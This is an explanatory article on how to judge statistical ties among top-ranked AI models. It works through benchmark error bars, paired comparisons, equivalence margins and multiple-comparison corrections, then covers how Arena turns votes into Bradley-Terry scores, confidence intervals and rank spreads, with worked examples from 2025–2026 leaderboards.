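# Naming a single best AI model when the top ranks are statistically tied

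## What a statistical tie at the top of a ranking means

Public rankings score AI models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Most use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that a program marks right or wrong, and list the models on a leaderboard by the share of tasks they solve. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), users instead vote between two anonymous answers. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between two competitors' scores determines the probability that one beats the other. Those who act on such rankings include organisations choosing a model, researchers claiming a record and funders judging progress (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026, *SOTA or Luck?*).

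Benchmark scores are noisy. A model that attempts the same task twice may succeed only once, and the 500 tasks in a benchmark are one set of many that its makers could have written. Near the top of a leaderboard, the gaps between models are often smaller than this noise. Two models are statistically tied when the difference between their scores is too small, given the noise, to show which is better. One may still be better than the other by enough to matter.

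### Three meanings of "the best model"

Someone who calls a model the best may mean only that it has the highest observed score, which anyone can check in the table. A stronger claim is that it has the highest true score, which is the share of tasks it would solve from an endless supply of similar ones. Nobody observes the true score, so it has to be estimated from the test results. The claim that the model will serve a given user best is stronger still, and it depends on the user's work and budget.

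Estimating a model's true score from its observed score requires an assumption about where the tasks came from. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. A report from the US standards agency NIST, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), makes the same distinction between "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the benchmark's own questions, and "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Sometimes only the particular questions matter, as with a driving test whose questions are public, an example from Wang (2025) in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. With most benchmarks, though, people don't care about the particular tasks for their own sake.

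Adding more tasks of the same kind to a benchmark can't show whether the model with the highest true score is the best one for a particular user. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) compared 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. A model could rank clearly first in one subject but not in another, and the models were almost indistinguishable in virology, so a virologist learns little from the overall winner. The statistics below concern which model has the highest true score.

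### Standard error and confidence interval

On a hypothetical benchmark of 500 tasks, model A solves 396 (79.2%) and model B solves 394 (78.8%), so a leaderboard ranks A first.

The standard error measures how far an observed score typically falls from the true one. When each of n tasks is marked right or wrong and a model gets a share p of them right, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For A, this is √(0.792 × 0.208 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points, and B's is the same to one decimal place. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so A's runs from 75.6% to 82.8% and B's from 75.2% to 82.4%.

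The method used to compute a 95% confidence interval captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples, if every assumption behind it holds. Any single interval either contains the true value or doesn't, so it is wrong to conclude that A's true score has a 95% chance of lying between 75.6% and 82.8%. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) includes this mistake in a long list of common errors.

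The formula is valid only if each task is drawn independently, but many benchmarks include several questions about one passage or the same question in several languages. On the reading test DROP, Miller found that accounting for these clusters tripled the standard error.

### Comparing two models task by task

Comparing A and B requires the standard error of the difference between their scores. If the scores come from unrelated sets of tasks, this is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), here about 2.6 points. The 95% interval for the 0.4-point gap is then −4.6 to +5.4 points.

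But A and B attempted the same 500 tasks. A hard task tends to be hard for both, so an unlucky draw of tasks lowers both scores, and much of the effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A paired comparison uses this by comparing the models task by task. Say both models solve 365 tasks and neither solves 75. All the evidence about which model is ahead then comes from the remaining 60 tasks, of which A alone solves 31 and B alone solves 29.

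If b and c are the two disagreement counts, the standard error of the paired difference is √((b + c) − (b − c)²/n)/n. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) applies this formula to models before and after extra training. Here the standard error is √(60 − 4/500)/500, or about 1.5 points. The interval for the difference shrinks to between −2.6 and +3.4 points, and zero is still well inside it.

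Comparing the disagreements to coin tosses gives the same result with less algebra. If the models were truly equal, each of the 60 disagreements would be as likely to go one way as the other. Sixty tosses of a fair coin produce a split at least as uneven as 31 to 29 about 90% of the time. Statisticians call that probability a p-value, and by convention they treat a difference as significant when it is below 5%. With 60 disagreements, the split would have to be at least 39 to 21 to be significant.

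How much pairing helps depends on how alike the models are. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness*, the paired standard errors ranged from 18% to 91% of the unpaired ones; in the invented case, the figure is 60%. Wang, a researcher at Meta, ran paired comparisons on more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb on many benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. Readers who have only the published scores can use this rule to estimate the paired standard error.

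Asking each question several times and averaging the results helps further, because it removes the noise in a model's answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the smallest significant gap at 11 points for an unpaired comparison, 8 for a paired one, and 2 to 4 for a paired one with averaging. Averaging doesn't remove the chance variation that comes from which problems are in the set.

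A 0.4-point lead is still too small for a 500-task benchmark to detect reliably. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives a formula for the number of tasks a benchmark needs to detect a gap of a given size with 80% probability. If A and B continued to disagree on 12% of tasks and A's true lead were 0.4 points, the benchmark would need roughly 59,000 tasks. With 500 tasks, the smallest gap it can detect with that probability is about 4.3 points.

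### Why overlapping intervals are not a test

Leaderboards that show uncertainty usually print one interval per model. Two models can differ by a statistically significant amount even when their intervals overlap, so the natural practice of calling any overlap a tie is too strict.

Let two independent scores each have an interval of half-width h. The intervals separate only when the scores are 2h apart. The standard error of the difference, however, is √2 times that of one score, since two independent errors partly offset each other, so the difference is significant once the gap passes √2 × h, or about 1.41h. Between 1.41h and 2h the intervals overlap and the difference is significant all the same. Shared tasks lower the bar again. For models like A and B, with h at about 3.6 points, the three thresholds are far apart:

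| Rule for declaring a difference | Smallest gap that passes |
|---|---|
| The two 95% intervals no longer overlap | 7.1 points |
| Test of the difference, independent tasks | 5.0 points |
| Test of the difference, shared tasks with 60 disagreements | 3.0 points |

Readers can judge significance by eye from the intervals if the scores are independent. Cumming (2008) calculates in *Inference by eye* that intervals which just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.01, and that they can overlap by about half the length of one arm before the p-value reaches 0.05. Another method is to draw narrower intervals. Simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values* found that the overlap of 84% intervals best matches a 5% test of the difference. Neither method accounts for both models being tested on the same tasks. Suppose A and B had split their disagreements 39 to 21, leaving B on 378 tasks, or 75.6%.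 B's interval would extend to 79.4% and include A's score. For independent scores, as Greenland and colleagues note, that rules out significance, yet the paired p-value would be about 0.03.

When two models' confidence intervals don't overlap, their scores differ significantly, under the assumptions used to compute the intervals. *XREPOTEST* (2026), a benchmark for writing software tests, can therefore safely count a model as distinguishable from the runner-up when their intervals don't overlap, though this rule will miss some real leads. It also runs paired tests. Overlapping intervals don't prove a tie. In *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026), the intervals for Gemini and Grok overlapped, but the difference between them was significant (p = 0.035). Of 546 shared items, one model was right where the other was wrong on 17, and the reverse was true on 6.

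### Unproven, equal, and too small to matter

The interval for A's lead, −2.6 to +3.4 points, contains zero, but it also contains a 3-point lead for A and a 2-point lead for B. The data are compatible with all three, so a tie does not show that the models are equal. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines claims that a shrunken model performs as well as the original, notes that "with a small enough evaluation, nothing is detectable". If a tie counted as equality, a developer could make two models look equal by running fewer tests.

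Showing that two models are nearly equal takes a different test. The analyst chooses a margin in advance, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and then checks whether the entire 90% interval for the difference lies within that margin in either direction. (This is the same as running two one-sided tests at 5% each.) For A and B the interval runs from −2.1 to +2.9, so the models count as equivalent with a 3-point margin but not with a 2-point margin. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) uses 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. By that standard, the results show neither that A and B differ nor that they are equivalent, and the sensible conclusion is that 500 tasks are too few to tell.

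On a large enough benchmark, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. *Safety Under Scaffolding* measured how safety scores shift when a model runs inside a scaffold, the software that organises its steps. The effect of one scaffold, ReAct, was statistically significant (p = 0.017) but demonstrably smaller than 2 points. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, reports four models whose scores in the two languages differed significantly, by up to 4.8 points, and describes them as "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". It used an equivalence margin of 10 points. A 4.8-point gap could not have passed as equivalent with a margin of 2, so readers need to know the margin to interpret a claim of equivalence.

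The 5% threshold is a convention, and some results fall very close to it. Kotawala cites two older models whose scores differ by 0.46 points on HellaSwag, a benchmark of 10,042 questions. One standard test gives a p-value of 0.049 and another gives 0.054. It would be odd to declare a winner or a tie depending on which test was used. Fisher (2026), in *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a journal editorial, tells authors to stop issuing such verdicts, report the size of the difference with its error, and let readers weigh the evidence. That is harder to do in a ranked list, because some model has to be listed first.

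### Many models at once

A leaderboard with k models has k(k − 1)/2 pairs to compare, so one with nine models has 36. If all nine were truly equal and an analyst tested every pair at the 5% level, the analyst would on average find 36 × 0.05 = 1.8 differences that don't exist. The usual remedy for this multiple-comparisons problem is to control the family-wise error rate, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) defines as the probability of even one false positive across all the comparisons.

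The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the 36 pairs needs a p-value of at most 0.05/36, or about 0.0014. Holm's method is less strict, comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35, and so on, until one misses its threshold. Gemini and Grok were one of four pairs tested, and Holm's correction raised their p-value from 0.035 to 0.104, so the difference between them was no longer significant.

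In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) applied Holm's correction for multiple comparisons to a 2024 table of nine models' scores on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant, including the one at the top, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by 0.8 points. That gap would have been significant at the 5% level if tested alone. Chandrahas had only the published totals and could not pair the models' answers question by question, so three is an upper bound on the number of non-significant gaps, and a paired analysis might well have separated the top two models.

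Kotawala had question-level results for the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions. For four of the nine pairs of models adjacent in the ranking, the benchmark had too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% probability, even before correcting for multiple comparisons. Accounting for questions clustering by subject raised the count to six.

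## How Arena turns votes into scores

Arena has no answer key, so it relies on visitors' votes. Visitors type any prompt, read answers from two models, and vote for one answer, "tie" or "both are bad". They see the models' names only after voting. Arena's founders, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, chose comparisons over absolute marks because it is hard to get many strangers to use the same grading scale (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024). By January 2024 they had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users.

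The Bradley-Terry model takes the opponent's score into account in every vote. Ranking by share of wins instead would make an AI model that mostly met weak opponents look better than it is.

### Score gaps and win probabilities

If model A's score is d points above model B's, the probability that a user prefers A's answer is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The gap between two models' scores gives the share of votes the higher-scored model is expected to win. With no gap, the share is 50%. A 20-point lead raises it to only 52.9%, a 100-point lead to 64.0%, and a 400-point lead to 90.9%, or odds of 10 to 1. The scale imitates chess ratings, and Arena calls the conversion to it "purely cosmetic".

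Since the formula uses only the gap between two models' scores, adding 100 points to every score changes no prediction. The votes therefore can't determine where zero lies, so it has to be set by convention. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Arena sets an older open model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, at 1,114 points. The paper's own analysis sets the same model at 0, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The sample output of *Arena-Rank*, the LMArena software behind the leaderboard, puts Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1,124, but that sample has no reference model, so the score can't be compared with a score of 1,524 on the website.

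### Fitting the scores to the votes

Suppose each pair of models among X, Y and Z has been compared 100 times. X beat Y 60 times, Y beat Z 60 times, and X beat Z 64 times. The first two results each imply a gap of about 70 points. Together they put X about 140 points above Z, so X should have beaten Z about 69 times, not 64. No three scores reproduce all three results, so Arena looks for the scores that fit best overall.

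Given any candidate scores, the formula assigns a probability to each vote's actual outcome. The product of these probabilities over all votes is the likelihood of those scores. The estimate is the best fit, meaning the set of scores with the highest likelihood. For the three invented models, the best fit puts X 57 points above Y and Y 57 points above Z.

| Pair | Actual wins in 100 | Wins predicted at the best fit |
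|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 60 | 58.1 |
| Y against Z | 60 | 58.1 |
| X against Z | 64 | 65.9 |

Each model's predicted total of wins now equals its actual total. X won 124 times, and 58.1 + 65.9 = 124.

The same calculation is a logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, set it out as a table with a row for each vote and a column for each model. Each row has +1 for the model on the left of the screen, −1 for the model on the right, and 0 for every other model. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won. The regression coefficient for each column is that model's score before conversion to the chess-like scale.

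Upsets move the scores much more than expected results do. A vote's effect is proportional to the difference between the outcome and the predicted probability. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, the difference is 0.1 if it wins and 0.9 if it loses.

Some pairs of models meet far more often than others, and a new model starts with few votes. Arena corrects for this by weighting each battle in inverse proportion to how often such battles appear, and it improved this scheme in July 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, these weights keep the policy for choosing which models meet from biasing the scores. They also widen the intervals, because a few heavily weighted votes have more influence on the result.

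LMSYS, the research group that launched Arena, published the site's first leaderboard in *Chatbot Arena* (2023). The leaderboard used Elo ratings, which are familiar from chess and change after every game. In a December 2023 update, LMSYS switched to fitting all the votes at once, which gave steadier ratings and more precise intervals. However, Elo ratings adapt when the voters or their prompts change, whereas a fit to all past votes keeps averaging over the old ones.

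### How Arena computes the intervals

A different sample of votes would have given somewhat different scores. Until July 2025, Arena measured this variation with the bootstrap. A computer draws votes at random from the real ones, putting each back after drawing it, until the new set is as large as the original. It then refits the scores and repeats the process many times. A model's interval spans the middle 95% of its refitted scores.

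Refitting is slow when there are many votes, so Arena now calculates the intervals with a formula. According to the changelog, the formula is based on the central limit theorem for M-estimators, a class that includes logistic regression. This is the theory behind the "sandwich" variance that Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2024. The sandwich variance depends on how sharply the likelihood falls as the scores move away from the best fit, and on how much the actual votes scatter around their predicted probabilities. Because it estimates that scatter from the votes, whereas a simpler formula would derive it from the Bradley-Terry model, the intervals stay valid in large samples even if the model's win probabilities are somewhat wrong. Arena found that its new intervals closely matched the bootstrap ones.

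The formula gives a variance for each score, and the square root of the variance is the standard error. In the *Arena-Rank* sample, the variance for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 10.85, so its 95% interval is 1124.1 ± 6.5. Arena uses these intervals to derive each model's rank spread, the range of ranks it could hold.

### Carbon and Argon in November 2026

Two Google models topped Arena's overall table in the week of 16 to 22 November 2026. The figures below come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

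| Rank | Model | Score | Interval | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1527 | ±10 | 4,262 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1520 | ±5 | 27,193 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1513 | ±9 | 5,555 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1511 | ±6 | 16,158 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 1503 | ±3 | 84,188 |

Carbon's seven-point lead over Argon implies an expected win rate of 51.0%, an edge so small that confirming it would take thousands of direct contests. With n decisive votes between two closely matched models, the standard error of the win rate is √(0.25/n), so the 95% interval extends 0.98/√n on either side of the observed rate. If the observed rate is 51.0%, the interval excludes 50% only after about 9,500 votes. But if the true rate is 51.0%, the observed rate would fall below that half the time by chance, so 9,500 votes would give only a 50% chance of a significant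 result. An 80% chance would take about 19,000 votes.

Carbon had 4,262 votes across all its opponents. If Arena had drawn those opponents evenly from 50 other models, Carbon would have met Argon about 85 times.

Most of the evidence about Carbon and Argon therefore comes from their battles against other models. If Carbon beats Muse Wonder more often than Argon does, that counts in Carbon's favour. An indirect comparison like this is less precise for the same number of votes, because it contains the noise of two comparisons. Matching the precision of 9,500 direct votes would take about 19,000 votes for each model against other opponents, or 38,000 in all. Lopsided battles would require even more votes, because a vote between a model with a 90% chance of winning and one with a 10% chance provides about a third of the information in a vote between equals.

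The published intervals allow a rough test of the gap. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the half-width for the difference is √(10² + 5²), or 11.2 points. The interval for Carbon's lead then runs from −4 to +18 points, which corresponds to a win rate between 49.4% and 52.6%. Because this interval includes zero, Carbon and Argon are statistically tied. Their 31,000 votes measure the gap about as precisely as 3,700 direct votes between them would. If the gap stayed at seven points, Carbon's interval would have to narrow to about ±5 for the difference to be statistically significant, which would take roughly as many votes as Argon has.

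Those widths also show that Arena's scale uses base 10, as chess ratings do. Huang and colleagues and some of Arena's own posts write the win formula with e (2.718) instead of 10, and then multiply the scores by 400. Under that formula, a seven-point lead would mean an expected win rate of only 50.4%, and a model with 4,262 votes would have an interval of about ±24 points. With base 10, the expected interval is about ±10, which is what Arena published for Carbon.

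### Tied votes

A tied vote means that one user preferred neither of two answers, which is different from a statistical tie between two models' scores. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli et al., 2025) found that more than a third of the Arena votes it studied were ties. The Bradley-Terry formula allows only wins and losses, so Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model, according to both Ameli et al. and Huang et al.

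Because a tie counts as half a win, an expected "win rate" of 51.0% is a share of points. If a third of the votes between Carbon and Argon were ties, Carbon would win 34.3% of votes outright and get the other 16.7 percentage points from ties. It would win 51.5% of the decisive votes. Confirming its lead would then take about 6,300 votes, of which 4,200 would be decisive. The figure of 9,500 assumes no ties.

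Counting a tie as half a win is convenient but doesn't explain when ties happen. Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 that a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference between two competitors is below some threshold. If π is e raised to a model's score (before conversion to the chess-like scale), then A beats B with probability π_A/(π_A + νπ_B), where ν is at least 1 and grows with the threshold. When ν = 1, there are no ties and the formula reduces to the ordinary one. When ν = 2, two equal models each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time. Ties become rarer as the gap between the models grows.

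A single threshold for ties fitted Arena's votes badly. Ameli and colleagues found errors of more than 10% in the predicted ties with both Rao and Kupper's formula and Davidson's. When they gave each pair of models its own threshold, built from a contribution by each model, those errors fell about a hundredfold. Errors in the predicted wins and losses fell by a similar factor. The package that LMArena released as the software behind its leaderboards contains only the Bradley-Terry model and an extension for features of the answers or their context, with no threshold for ties.

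### Correcting for style and position

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long and neatly formatted. Li and colleagues built Arena's style control to separate this effect from that of the answer's substance. They added columns to the regression for the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. Each column gets its own coefficient, as each model does. The models' scores then estimate how they would compare if their answers were alike in length and formatting.

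The length column holds the difference in length between the two answers divided by their combined length. A difference of 20 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) gives a value of 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. Length mattered much more than formatting. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to share first place on hard prompts. Arena later added emojis and emotional tone to the list of features.

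Whether style control makes the ranking fairer depends on why long answers win. If users are impressed by length itself, style control removes a bias. But a model that sets out its reasoning will write more and may also be right more often, in which case style control removes credit the model earned. Li and colleagues acknowledged this problem, which observational data can't resolve, and hoped to run randomised trials. In August 2025 Arena went back to ranking without style control by default on its search leaderboard, because style had different effects there.

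The changelog for 12 May 2026 describes two more corrections. Since March, Arena had been turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and it now began to count those votes. In them, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier turns of the conversation. Arena added a column to the regression for each bias, so that the new coefficients measure these advantages separately from the models' scores. The corrections apply to the text, vision, search and document leaderboards.

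### What the intervals leave out

An interval of ±10 describes how far a score would typically move if Arena collected the same number of votes again, from the same kinds of people asking the same kinds of things. It doesn't include movement from changes in who votes, what they ask or which votes Arena counts, all of which change in practice. The battles Arena added in May 2026 have longer and harder prompts, with more coding, than the rest. In July 2026 Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. Arena also labels some scores "preliminary" when they come from votes cast before the model's release, and warns that these scores may shift as prompts and votes change after the launch.

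Arena's published formulas also don't account for one person casting several votes. The 2024 dataset had an average of 2.7 votes per user. If one user's votes tend to go the same way, they contain less information than the same number of votes from different users, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formulas estimate. Clustered benchmark questions cause the same problem.

A second assumption is that one scale can describe everyone's preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A's win rate against C must be at least as high as both of those win rates. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. After 10,000 votes on each pair, the best fit gives all three models the same score, with narrow intervals, and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. All three predictions are wrong, and more votes would narrow the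 intervals without correcting the predictions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Arena, also stresses that the ranking's reliability depends on the model's assumptions.

*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of a milder failure, in which judges agreed about which models were better but differed in how well they could tell. Ordinary Bradley-Terry intervals then contained the true scores less than 95% of the time, and the shortfall grew with more data because the intervals kept shrinking around biased estimates. Letting each judge have a separate sensitivity restored the coverage. The paper is about AI judges, and although Arena's human voters surely differ in this ability too, the simulation doesn't show how much this distorts Arena's scores. The sandwich formula can't remove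 such a bias, because it measures variation around the best fit even when that fit is wrong.

The overall score is also an average over whatever users happen to ask. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) estimated scores for ten models from a public set of about 140,000 Arena votes, letting each model's score vary with the type of prompt. They gave each model a rank confidence interval, a range of ranks built to contain its true rank 95% of the time. Grok-4 ranked first on creative prompts (interval 1 to 1) and last on complex coding prompts (10 to 10). Qwen-Max ranked ninth on creative prompts (4 to 10) and second on complex coding prompts (1 to 3).

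These are predictions for combinations of labels, such as a prompt with six labels including code, complex and technical, and they assume that each label adds a fixed amount to a model's score. Even so, the reversals are too large to dismiss as noise. In a separate analysis of five older models, a GPT-4 version was clearly first for prompts shorter than 240 tokens. Beyond 1,127 tokens, each of the five could have held any rank because there was too little evidence about long prompts.

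Huang and colleagues also tested the top ranks by looking for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every set is impossible, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the votes that contributed most, and refitted the scores to see whether the leader changed. The refitted scores confirm any change of leader they report, but the search may miss smaller sets that would also do so.

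| Data | Votes or games removed to change the leader | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, the top two models were versions of GPT-4. The two votes were losses by the second-placed version to Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7b, which ranked 43rd and 45th. Both were upsets, which move a score more than other votes do. The ranking on MT-bench, a set of 80 designed questions with expert judges, was much harder to overturn. Huang and colleagues credit the questions and the judges, but MT-bench also covered only six models, and they found that a ranking is harder to overturn when the scores are further apart.

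A couple of votes will always be enough to swap two scores that are almost equal, so it is easy to read too much into the two votes. Ordinary chance doesn't remove exactly the most damaging votes, and the basketball result suggests that this sensitivity isn't unique to chatbots. Carbon's lead in November 2026 was harder to overturn this way. If its matches were roughly even, someone would have had to remove about 86 of its wins, or 2% of its votes, to bring it down to Argon's score. But the lead was worth only about 43 wins in 4,262 votes, and chance alone can easily shift the number of wins in that many even matches by 60 in either direction.

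## How Arena reports rank when intervals overlap

Until November 2025, Arena let models share a rank. LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* for October 2025 lists four models in first place for text: Gemini 2.5 Pro with 1451 points, Claude Opus 4.1 with 1446, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 1445 and GPT-4.5 with 1441. ChatGPT-4o was second with 1440, one point behind GPT-4.5, even though the models sharing first place were up to ten points apart.

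These ranks came from a column headed Rank (UB), for "upper bound", and contracts on the betting exchange Kalshi referred to that column by name. A model's Rank (UB) was one plus the number of models whose score intervals lay entirely above its own. The first seven ranks in Cherry Studio's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), a June 2025 copy of the board, fit this rule: 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 5. The sixth model, from xAI, scored 1417, and its interval reached 1421. Only two models had intervals entirely above 1421, so it ranked third. The seventh model ranked fifth because only four of the six models with higher scores had intervals entirely above its own.

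This rule favoured models with few votes, because fewer votes give a wider interval with a higher upper end. In October 2025 GPT-4.5 had 14,644 votes and ChatGPT-4o had 40,052. Arena's intervals for those vote counts are usually about ±6 and ±4, which would put the upper ends at 1447 and 1444. The lower end for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been about 1447, so GPT-4.5 just reached it and ChatGPT-4o fell short. With the same score but fewer votes, ChatGPT-4o would probably have shared first place.

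### Raw rank and rank spread

LMArena announced a new method for reporting ranks on 14 November 2025. The rank column now shows the raw rank, a model's position by score alone, and no two models share one. Ties now appear in a second column, the rank spread. The scores and their intervals stayed the same. LMArena said it made the change because the new ranks would be easier to interpret and would reflect statistical uncertainty more accurately. It credited users' suggestions for the decision.

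The rank spread runs from the best rank a model could hold to the worst:

best rank of M = 1 + the number of models whose lower end is above M's upper end

worst rank of M = 1 + the number of other models whose upper end is above M's lower end

The best rank is the old Rank (UB), so the spread adds only the worst rank. Arena calculates the best rank by assuming that M's true score is at the top of its interval and every other model's is at the bottom, and it calculates the worst rank by assuming the reverse.

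Arena's published formula omits the word "other". Read literally, it would count M itself, because M's upper end is always above its own lower end, and every worst rank would be one place too low. Arena's tables don't contain this mistake. On the search leaderboard of 3 December 2025, LMArena (2025) gave the last of 13 models a spread of 12 to 13, whereas the literal formula would have put its worst rank at 14.

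A model's rank spread depends on how many other models have similar scores, as well as on how noisy its own score is. In Arena's overall table from autumn 2026, the leading model and the 24th both have intervals of ±10. The leader's rank spread is 1 to 3, while the 24th model's is 9 to 50 because dozens of models have scores close to its own.

Arena describes the raw ranking as its best estimate of the true order, which is reasonable, but a best estimate can still be very uncertain. A reader who copies only the rank column now always finds exactly one leader. On Arena's redesigned text page of 22 November 2026, the caption for Gemini 4 Carbon reads "7 points above rank 2". On the page for software questions, Arena lists Carbon as "1 point above rank 2", a lead that implies winning 50.1% of votes.

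### Spreads in the table of 3 August 2026

The rank spreads below come from applying Arena's formulas to a table that IT之家 published on 3 August 2026, which lists the top ten models and, below them, only Chinese ones. Some worst ranks could be lower than shown, because the table omits other models. The rest are exact if no omitted model has an interval wider than ±10, the widest in the table. Arena has released its full leaderboard history, so anyone can add the missing models. The "thinking" versions reason at length before they answer.

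| Raw rank | Model | Score | Votes | Best rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 1509 ±6 | 17,799 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 1505 ±4 | 67,203 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 4.7 (thinking) | 1502 ±4 | 54,781 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1497 ±4 | 70,970 | 2 | at least 11 |
| 5 | Qwen3.8-Max | 1496 ±10 | 3,327 | 1 | at least 13 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1492 ±4 | 55,992 | 4 | at least 11 |
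| 9 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 1490 ±6 | 12,086 | 4 | at least 14 |

Fable 5's interval runs from 1503 to 1515. No model has an interval entirely above 1515, so Fable 5's best rank is 1. Three other models have upper ends above 1503, the two thinking versions of Opus (1509 and 1506) and Qwen (1506), so Fable 5's worst rank is 4. The published scores are rounded, and a few endpoints coincide, so some of these ranks could be off by one.

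Under the old rule, four models would have shared first place in August, including Qwen, which was fifth by score. Opus 4.6 would have ranked second, although it scored one point higher than Qwen and had 21 times as many votes.

### Overlapping spreads do not mean a tie

Arena's announcement concludes that "two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap". An invented board of four models shows why this is wrong.

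| Model | Score interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1510–1512 | 1–3 |
| B | 1505–1511 | 1–4 |
| D | 1505–1511 | 1–4 |
| C | 1503–1506 | 2–4 |

A's lowest plausible score is four points above C's highest, so A is clearly better. Yet both of their rank spreads include ranks 2 and 3. A could be third if B and D were both above it, and C could be second if B and D were both below it. These can't both happen, and A is above C in every order the intervals allow. The spreads don't show this because Arena computes each one separately.

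The August table has the same problem. Arena's rule treats Fable 5 and Muse Spark 1.1 as tied because each could be fourth, even though Fable 5 led by 19 points. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 95% interval for that lead is ±8.5, and two equal models would produce a lead this large for Fable 5 by chance only about once in 200,000 times. Arena's own published spreads also include such cases. In the autumn table, Google's leading model has a spread of 1 to 3 and the fourth model, from Anthropic, has a spread of 3 to 10. These spreads overlap at rank 3, although the models' score intervals, 1516 to 1536 and 1501 to 1513, do not overlap.

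If two models' rank spreads don't overlap, their score intervals don't either. Suppose the score intervals of X and a lower-scoring model Y do overlap. Any model clearly above Y could also be above X, and so could Y itself. X's worst rank is therefore worse than Y's best rank, so their spreads overlap. Separate spreads are thus good evidence that two models differ, but they are a stricter requirement than separate score intervals, which are already stricter than a test of the difference.

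Even with a perfect test for each pair, ties would not be transitive, meaning that two models can each be tied with a third but not with each other. In August, Opus 4.7 (thinking) was statistically tied with Qwen, which was 6 points behind it, because the interval for that gap was ±10.8. Qwen was tied with ordinary Opus 4.7, which was 4 points further back. But Opus 4.7 (thinking) led ordinary Opus 4.7 by 10 points, with an interval of only ±5.7, so those two were not tied. No grouping of these three models can keep every tied pair together and every distinguishable pair apart. Precise scores don't prevent this. If every model's score were equally precise and a gap had to exceed 7 points to be significant, models scoring 1500, 1505 and 1510 would have the same pattern of ties.

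### Rank confidence intervals from pairwise tests

Statisticians can put a range on a rank more rigorously by testing the differences between models directly. Avelar Menendez and colleagues warn that ranks inferred from separate score intervals are generally invalid, because their coverage can be too high or too low depending on the true scores. They follow Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and Wilhelm (2024), who developed inference for ranks to compare neighbourhoods and countries.

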